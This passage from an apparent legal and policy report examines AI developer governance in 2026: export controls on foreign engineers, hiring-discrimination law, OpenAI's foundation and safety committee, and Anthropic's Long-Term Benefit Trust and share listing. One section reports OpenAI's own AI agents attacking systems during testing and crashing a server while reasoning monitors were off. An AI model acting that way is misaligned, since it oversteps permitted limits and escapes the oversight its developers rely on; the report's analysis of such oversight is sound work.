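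An engineer who works directly with the weights is in a different position, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users but would apply to Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of those employees might be best able to fix the fault that worried the government.

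Even for those employees, the regulation cited in Commerce's letter does not clearly support a restriction on every nationality. It concerns military intelligence in a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, so it could support keeping model weights from a Chinese citizen, but not obviously from a Canadian. The letter also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology, which may be a better basis for so broad a restriction.

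No court had decided these questions by the time Commerce lifted the controls. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but an affected engineer would have struggled to sue because Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from ordinary judicial review. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the second letter did little to clarify when access to a model counts as an export. Another developer could receive a similar letter without warning and have to decide the same day which of its engineers may keep working.

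### Discrimination law and the case against SpaceX

A developer that hires only citizens because it is worried about export law would usually be breaking the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA). The INA forbids employers with at least four staff to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring, recruitment and dismissal, unless another law or a government contract requires it. The INA and export law conflict less than Orrick's *How to Avoid Immigration Related Discrimination* (2023) suggests, because they divide workers into almost the same groups.

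| Worker | Does the deemed-export rule apply? | Does the INA ban citizenship-status discrimination in hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | Yes |
| Green-card holder | No | Usually, but not for some who delay applying for citizenship |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | Yes |
| H-1B worker | Yes | No |

A company can therefore treat the first three groups alike, and seek a licence only for someone in the fourth who needs to see controlled technology. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) reports that the department's investigators have found employers breaking the INA because they misunderstood export law. General Motors, for example, paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the department's finding that the company's export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The company had demanded foreign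 passports from green-card holders who had already proved their right to work.

The Justice Department brought a larger case against SpaceX in August 2023. It alleged that from 2018 to 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to consider or hire them. It also alleged that senior SpaceX officials took part in discouraging applicants. According to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk’s SpaceX*, the department said SpaceX had wrongly claimed that federal law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders.

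No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The case began before an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the executive branch. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025), SpaceX persuaded a federal court in Texas that the system for appointing these judges was probably unconstitutional, and the court halted the proceedings. In February 2025, a month after Trump took office with Musk as an adviser, the Justice Department moved to drop the case. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that it did so with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same case again. The dismissal left the law unchanged, and a refugee refused a job at xAI, now part of SpaceX, could still file a new complaint.

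Developers can also break the INA by favouring foreign workers. Facebook agreed to pay up to $14.25 million in 2021, and Apple up to $25 million in 2023, to settle claims that they had made it harder for American workers to apply for jobs that the companies wanted to give to visa holders seeking green cards. The Trump administration has made such cases a priority. An AI developer that wants to sponsor a researcher for a green card must therefore still advertise the job properly.

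An H-1B worker cannot bring a citizenship-status discrimination claim under the INA, but other laws may offer protection. Section 1981 of title 42, a civil rights statute dating from 1866, gives everyone in the country the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that it bars private employers from discriminating against non-citizens. In *Rajaram v. Meta* (2024), the same court held that it also protects citizens against employers who prefer to hire visa holders.

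Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, regardless of a worker's visa. If a developer rejected a Chinese-born American citizen for fear of spying, the applicant would have a strong claim, unless the job fell within a narrow exception for positions that require security clearance. Developers do have reason to fear theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But Google's evidence against Ding was that he had copied files, and a developer can monitor copying by all its staff without asking where they were born.

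### China's travel limits on AI staff

China reportedly restricts foreign travel by some people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that the travellers might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had given up their passports and could not travel freely. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

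Chinese law lets officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they decide that the departure might endanger national security or interests. The government has not published a general travel ban for AI staff, so it is unclear how many people these instructions affect, or which are orders and which are only advice. The instructions do not seem to have brought many researchers home. A study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still did.

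American export controls can also restrict people by nationality, but they limit access to technology rather than travel. A foreign engineer who lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 could still have left Anthropic for OpenAI if OpenAI was willing to sponsor a visa. A DeepSeek engineer without a passport could change jobs within China but could not take a job in San Francisco.

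## OpenAI's board and its agreements with two attorneys general

A charity controls OpenAI, so public officials can take its directors to court if they neglect the charity's purpose. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring that gave OpenAI's investors ordinary shares, in return for about 20 commitments from OpenAI. The most important requires directors to disregard shareholders' profits when deciding safety and security questions.

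### How a charity came to control a company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on 8 December 2015. According to its filings (OpenAI, 2017), OpenAI was a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders, and was registered as a charity with California's attorney general. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity.

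The research soon cost more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment and pay staff in profit units. Returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and the charity would get everything above the caps. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Investors, including Microsoft, which committed about $13 billion, had no vote on who sat on the board.

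### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who lost his board seat and resigned from the company the same day.

The four directors had clear legal authority to do this, and no shareholders could vote them out. Reuters reported that some investors considered suing, but they would have had a weak case because they had been warned in the operating agreement that the mission came first.

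OpenAI's staff had more leverage. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. The threat was credible because California bans non-compete clauses, so OpenAI could not stop them from joining Microsoft. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

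Altman returned within five days. Three of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and one, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Nobody could force the directors out, so they could bargain over the terms. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

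Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, responded by asking California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the charity's dissolution. In a later letter, it argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The directors' dismissal of the chief executive fits poorly with that argument, because they used their power against the investors' wishes. The dismissal failed because the directors could not make anyone work for his replacement.

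### Charitable trust law

The attorneys general get their power over OpenAI from charitable trust law, which treats a charity's assets as held in trust for the purpose stated in its founding documents. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

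California's attorney general has similar powers under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The act covers charities that do business or hold assets in California, even if they incorporated elsewhere. The attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purpose, demand documents and testimony, and sue.

Directors can sometimes sue too. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning the college into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because an attorney general may not know about a breach or have time to pursue it.

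Whether California or Delaware law governs OpenAI's directors is open to dispute. Courts usually apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs. A petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website argues that California has jurisdiction because OpenAI built up its assets there and has little contact with Delaware. It cites *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which an appeals court applied California law to a chief executive's claim that a Delaware company had forced him out for complaining about misconduct. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) replied that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The October 2025 agreement avoided the dispute. It applies Delaware law to the directors' duties, and OpenAI accepted that a San Francisco court would settle any conflict over the agreement.

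### The argument over the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself, leaving the charity to fund work in areas such as health and education. It argued mainly that it needed money, writing in an open letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that AGI would take "far more resources than we'd initially imagined". According to The Fletcher School, investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. Altman said the profit caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many developers.

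Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. Lovely adds that the caps matter only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, so investors who wanted to remove them must have thought this possible. With the caps in place, the charity would then have received most of the gains. OpenAI could answer that a charity without money for research has little influence over how AGI develops. That is a reasonable argument for giving investors ordinary shares, but not for ending the charity's control.

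Former employees were among the plan's most active opponents. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped to organise a campaign called Not For Private Gain. In April 2025 former employees and others signed the campaign's *An Open Letter*, which argued to both attorneys general that removing the charity's control would violate the directors' duty to its beneficiaries. The same month, 12 former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Todor Markov, asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to consider a brief with a similar argument. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until 2024, former employees could have lost their equity for signing either document.

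OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control after all. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation created one. The final certificate creates this duty, but only for safety and security.

It is hard to tell how much the letters influenced this result. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review in October 2024, months before the campaign's first letter, and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In September 2025 she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also wrote to the board about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to make AI safe.

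### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October. The next day, Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" with nearly the same terms. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The table combines the two agreements with the company's charter, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) analyses.

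| Question | Answer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors? | Only the foundation's board | The right comes from special "Class N" shares, which the foundation may give up |
| Who can remove them? | The foundation's board, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders | The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months |
| What does the foundation own? | 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years | Its percentage falls when the company issues new shares |
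| When must directors put the mission first? | On safety and security issues, where they may consider nothing else | On other issues they may weigh it against shareholders' interests |
| What may the Safety and Security Committee stop? | The release of any model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The contract that sets out its approval rights is not public |
| What notice must the foundation give California? | 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its Class N rights, or moving either headquarters out of the state | The attorney general has no veto and would have to go to court |

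The foundation appoints directors through its Class N shares, so its power to do so does not depend on how much of the company it owns. If it kept those shares, it could appoint every director with only 1% of the ordinary stock. Others hold 74% of the stock, and Fortune (2026) treats that share as a measure of control when it reports that the foundation "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring. The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells its main assets or creates other shares that can elect directors.

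Other shareholders would find it difficult to remove a director the foundation supports. Based on October 2025 figures, holders of about 90% of the shares the foundation doesn't own would have to agree, including Microsoft, which owned about 27% of the company. The foundation would then choose the replacement.

The value of the foundation's stake has changed since then. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the New York Times, puts the foundation's assets at $167 billion in December 2026. The foundation's right to extra shares could be worth far more if OpenAI grows very quickly. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

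The mission-only rule partly addresses that worry. It bars directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders", and the foundation is a stockholder, so directors should not approve a risky release to make the foundation richer. They might still argue that more money for charitable work advances the mission.

The rule also does not require directors to choose the safest option. They must do what they think will make AGI benefit humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that releasing a useful model quickly would do that. The rule does not clearly cover other decisions that could affect safety, such as what the company lobbies for.

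Fortune also reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar at Tufts University, saw this as a sign that the company was putting profits ahead of safety. The change may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it has little effect on the directors' duties, because the memorandum uses the mission stated in the foundation's certificate of incorporation.

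### A board that supervises itself

The foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance and found that, in early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Those nine would have to dismiss themselves or close colleagues to use the foundation's main power. The tenth was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The agreements bar the committee's chair from the company's board but let him attend its meetings and see the information the board receives.

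Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the foundation had ever imposed its values on the business. Markov was more hopeful, telling Lovely that directors acting for the foundation still owe a legal duty to the mission, and that the attorneys general can enforce this duty. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The news site CalMatters asked OpenAI what else would protect the foundation's independence, but the company did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

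A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests could affect their judgement. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined in July. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten foundation directors, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A customer may want OpenAI's newest models soon, though it does not necessarily want OpenAI to take risks.

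### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars before leaving its board in 2018. He first sued in a California court in early 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity and then used his gifts to build a business that enriched them and Microsoft, and one of his central claims was breach of charitable trust. OpenAI said he was trying to slow a competitor to xAI.

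Musk's main legal difficulty was that donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their money unless they can show that they attached conditions to the gift or kept some interest in it. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring before trial because it was uncertain whether Musk's gifts had created a trust that he could enforce. According to Lovely, however, she made clear that she could block the restructuring if he had the right to sue.

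Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman went to trial in 2026, after the restructuring was complete. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk sought $150 billion and that the jury rejected his suit in May. The verdict does not prevent the attorneys general from suing, because they were not parties to the case. The California memorandum also reserves the state's rights in any other litigation.

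Musk lost the trial, but it gave outsiders sworn testimony from OpenAI's directors. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best public evidence against Weissman's claim that the foundation never constrains the business. The testimony did not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

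### Who can enforce the agreements

| Person or body | Can they go to court? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes, over a breach of the memorandum or of the foundation directors' charitable duties |
| Delaware's attorney general | Yes, on behalf of the foundation's beneficiaries |
| A dissenting foundation director | Possibly, under *Holt* or a similar Delaware rule |
| The foundation, as a shareholder | Yes, against the company's directors, though it could simply remove them |
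| Other large shareholders | Yes, over the company's duty to balance its public benefit with profit, but they have little financial reason to |
| Employees and the public | Generally not |

The memorandum sets no fines. If OpenAI failed to appoint a director or publish a report on time, a judge could order it to do so. Reversing the restructuring would be much harder, because investors have put in more money since, including $122 billion in a funding round in March 2026. California could have a stronger case for drastic action if OpenAI had misled it, because the attorney general agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete.

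A breach of the mission-only rule would be difficult to prove. If the directors approved a dangerous model to please investors, they would probably not record that reason. They could say that they judged the benefits to humanity greater than the risks, and courts are reluctant to second-guess such judgements. The attorneys general would need something like an email in which a director urged approval because a delay would hurt revenue. Not For Private Gain therefore recommends that the committee document its reasons for each major decision at the time.

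The attorneys general have good access to such evidence if they ask for it. California has the power to demand documents, and the memorandum also entitles the state's attorney general to see the contract that sets out the committee's approval rights. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The foundation must pay for outside experts to review any transaction that requires 21 days' notice, and the notice does not count until it includes all material facts.

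The public sees much less. The company must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around late October 2026. The memorandum does not specify how much the report must reveal about the committee's decisions.

An employee may be the only person outside the boardroom who knows why the company made a decision, but the memorandum gives employees no new protection. Section 1102.5 would protect someone who told the attorney general about a suspected breach of a charity statute. It might not protect someone who reported only a breach of the memorandum, which is an agreement and not a statute or regulation. A careful employee would therefore explain why the same conduct also violated the directors' legal duties.

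### The committee in 2026

The Hugging Face hack in July tested the new arrangements. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June, but advised that the company did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's tools for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on the tests. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack.

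The memorandum lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models and require it to reduce risks, as well as halt releases. Halting a release would not have prevented the attack, because the models attacked during testing. But the committee could have demanded better monitoring or a pause in testing if it had known about the earlier warnings. It is not public whether anyone told it about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

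Not For Private Gain rates the company as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, largely because of this incident. That rating goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. The incident suggests that OpenAI managed a serious risk badly, but the rule concerns what its directors consider, and there is no public evidence that they took part in the decision to resume testing or did so for profit.

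The criticism that the committee lacks resources is stronger. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum already requires the company to supply the staff and services that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. If the committee lacks staff, the foundation's directors have probably not insisted on getting any.

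OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in August because of its hacking abilities, then released it in early September. Syzov writes in a 2026 Ukrainian report, based on TechCrunch, that the committee has the final say on such releases and that Kolter had not publicly commented on the recent security incidents. The committee either approved Astra or chose not to stop it, and its reasons are not public. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that month addressed their open letter partly to the committee. The committee's powers concern how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it probably cannot reverse an individual dismissal.

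On 9 September Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback, announced that he was joining the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk enough. His appointment gives the committee more technical expertise and a member who has publicly committed to caution.

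It may also help OpenAI meet a deadline. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board by late October 2026, and Christiano would count if he serves only on the foundation's board. California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the foundation's board. The parties signed the memorandum in October 2025, so "current" could mean someone who was already a director then, which would exclude Christiano. California's attorney general would have little reason to sue over that word, because a new director with no seat on the company's board serves the rule's purpose at least as well.

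## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general can hold its directors to a charitable purpose as California's and Delaware's can at OpenAI. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own none of the company and elect most of its board. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and critics expect the listing to test its promise to put safety first, according to McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

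### One share and four board seats

The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of shares that Anthropic created in 2023 at the end of a fundraising round. The board then had five seats. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three.

The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The listing added new classes of shares around the trust's:

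| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | The public, founders and staff | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
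| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust does not fully control its fourth seat. The Associated Press reports that the trust nominates this director but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The trustees can therefore replace only three of the seven directors on their own. If the other three sided with management against these directors, the director in the shared seat would have the deciding vote.

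This condition may have been added at the time of the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force that October, lists four trust seats and does not mention it. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that reduces its rights, so if the condition was new, the trustees probably agreed to it.

### Who the trustees are and what they learn

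In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only one of the five trustees who started in 2023 still serving. Paul Christiano, another of those five, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

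Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. The trustees must notify the nominating committee before they choose, and Anthropic says they choose in consultation with the company. Neither step gives the committee or the company a veto, but a trustee who hopes to work well with management may hesitate to pick someone management dislikes.

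The trustees can choose directors and advise the board and executives, but they cannot give anyone at Anthropic orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's registration statement gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. The directors they elect owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and so may disagree with the trustees.

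Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Under the safety policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, executives also had to share their assessment of a powerful new model with the trust before going ahead. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. If it can, it would apparently have to do so by persuading or replacing directors, which may take longer than the decision itself.

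### How shareholders can override the trust

When Anthropic created the trust, it called the arrangement an experiment and included a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic did not publish the percentages at the time. Critics said outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders opposed.

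The charter in force in October 2026 had no such override. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops infers that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public then. A separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can elect, was not public either.

The listing changed who can overrule the trust. After a close reading of the registration statement, the blogger Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the employees' shares would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

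Outside investors now threaten the trust much less, because they cannot outvote the founders. But the founders run the company that the trust is supposed to check. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their motive to put profit first but does not remove it. Many employees own shares too.

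The founders' voting majority ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their company, while the trust's share does not expire. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are generally divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The trust should therefore become more powerful as founders leave or fall out.

### The duty to balance and who can enforce it

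Anthropic's directors, whoever elects them, must balance profit against the company's public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law does not specify how much weight to give each.

The law treats a director's balancing decision as satisfying their duties if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. This protects both a director who delays a profitable model for safety reasons and one who approves a risky release because the company needs revenue to keep up with its rivals.

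Shareholders of a private company can sue over the balance only if they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them. In a listed company, they need at least 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of around 17 billion. At the 20 November price of $88.91, a 2% stake would cost about $30 billion, while a $2 million stake is about 22,500 shares. A foundation or a group of concerned employees could now afford to bring a case that previously only a few of the largest investors could have brought.

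The trust apparently cannot sue on this ground, because its single share is far less than 2% of the total and has no market value. The trust's designers also gave the company and large, long-standing shareholders the power to enforce its terms, so if trustees neglected their duties, those entitled to complain would mostly be the people the trust is meant to restrain.

A shareholder who can sue may still lose, because directors can defend almost any considered decision and courts have had few chances to decide what would be too unbalanced. The strongest case would probably be against directors who never considered safety at all or who had a personal conflict of interest.

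A company can also give up its benefit status. xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had ended the status by May 2024. For more than a year, few outsiders seem to have noticed. xAI had no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, and Elon Musk controlled the company, so no independent body could object.

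Since 2020, such a change in Delaware has needed only an ordinary majority of the voting shares, unless a company's charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have that majority. But the board must approve the change first, so if all seven seats are filled, at least one director in the trust's seats would have to support it.

### What the stock-market listing changes

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent of management. It also requires independent directors to handle nominations and executive pay. A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these rules. Anthropic considers itself a controlled company because of the founders' share of the votes. The founders can therefore control the nominating committee, which has a say over the trust's fourth seat.

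The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. Within a year of listing, the committee must have at least three members, all independent. Shareholders elected three directors in October, but two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are executives and cannot serve on it. With that board, at least two of the committee's members would have to be directors elected by the trust. This would let those directors examine the finances closely, but the committee has no specific duty to examine the safety of models.

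Listed companies must publish audited annual accounts and quarterly results, and their senior officers must promptly report trades in the company's shares. One such report, *Form 4* (Rao, 2026), records that Anthropic's chief financial officer sold 830,000 shares on 27 November for about $75 million. The public can now see how much some executives gain from a high share price, but it learns less about the trustees, who have no shares to report.

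Benefit corporations must also report to shareholders on their public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic (2026) has promised to publish a report every year, and the first ends with commentary from the trust. The company wrote the rest and chose the goals it assessed itself against.

Investors can sue if the company misleads them, and buyers in the offering do not have to prove intent if the registration statement contained a serious false statement. Anthropic therefore has good reason to describe the trust accurately. Delaying a model for safety would not by itself make the registration statement false, because the company warned buyers about its unusual priorities. The risk of lawsuits may also lead the company to write vaguely. Mowshowitz thinks the registration statement understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Stavros Gadinis,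 the Berkeley law professor, is more optimistic, and told the Associated Press that the incentive for transparency could be as powerful as the company's other safeguards.

The listing also gave Anthropic's staff the whistleblower protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Overall, the listing has made Anthropic's duty to the public easier to enforce and strengthened the founders' position against the trust.

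### Whether the trust can restrain commercial pressure

The argument that the trust can restrain Anthropic starts with the trustees' independence. They hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) emphasised when it announced Bernanke's appointment, and investors cannot dismiss them. Four directors acting together could replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a release. Because the founders hold a majority of the general vote, a hostile buyer could not take over the company and then dismantle the trust. Executives who know this might act more cautiously even if no trustee intervenes.

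One objection to the trust is that such a body can have too much freedom. Fortune (2026) compares it with the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought it in 2000. When Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling in Israeli settlements, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", whatever the damage to Unilever. But Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, so the episode is at least as good an example of how an owner can get around an independent board.

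Most critics of Anthropic's trust think it has too little power. Gadinis said that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". The trustees could also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave with Sam Altman. Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote on some matters.

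Much of the commercial pressure on Anthropic also comes from contracts, which the trust cannot vote to cancel. Zinner reports that the company has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026. The company would still owe this money if its directors held back a model. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could afford a delay of some months, but a long pause would be much harder to afford.

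The trust's record so far supports its critics more than its defenders. Its first choice as a director, in 2024, was Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. It later chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival in April 2026 gave the trust's directors a majority on the board. All four are experienced executives, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Narasimhan does have relevant experience, since drug companies have to show their products are safe before selling them.

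The trust's majority on the board lasted about five weeks, until Kreps left in May. His seat was still empty in early October, leaving three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. While the seat was empty, Anthropic prepared its stock-market listing and the founders' special share. A body worried about commercial pressure would normally want its majority in place for such decisions, though the trustees may have had good reasons to take their time, and their three directors may have supported the plans anyway.

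There is no public record of the trust removing a director or stopping a release, though the trust may have changed decisions privately. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, delayed models, but the public learned this only because the committee's chair had to testify in Musk's lawsuit. No trustee is known to have testified about Anthropic. If the trust removes a director now, Anthropic will have to disclose the removal within four business days.

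## Governance duties in state law and the White House accord

No law required Anthropic to set up its trust. Governments have since begun to require or request some internal controls at every large developer. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, which neither state law requires.

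### What SB 53 requires inside the company

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its governance duties centre on the framework, a document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. According to the full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

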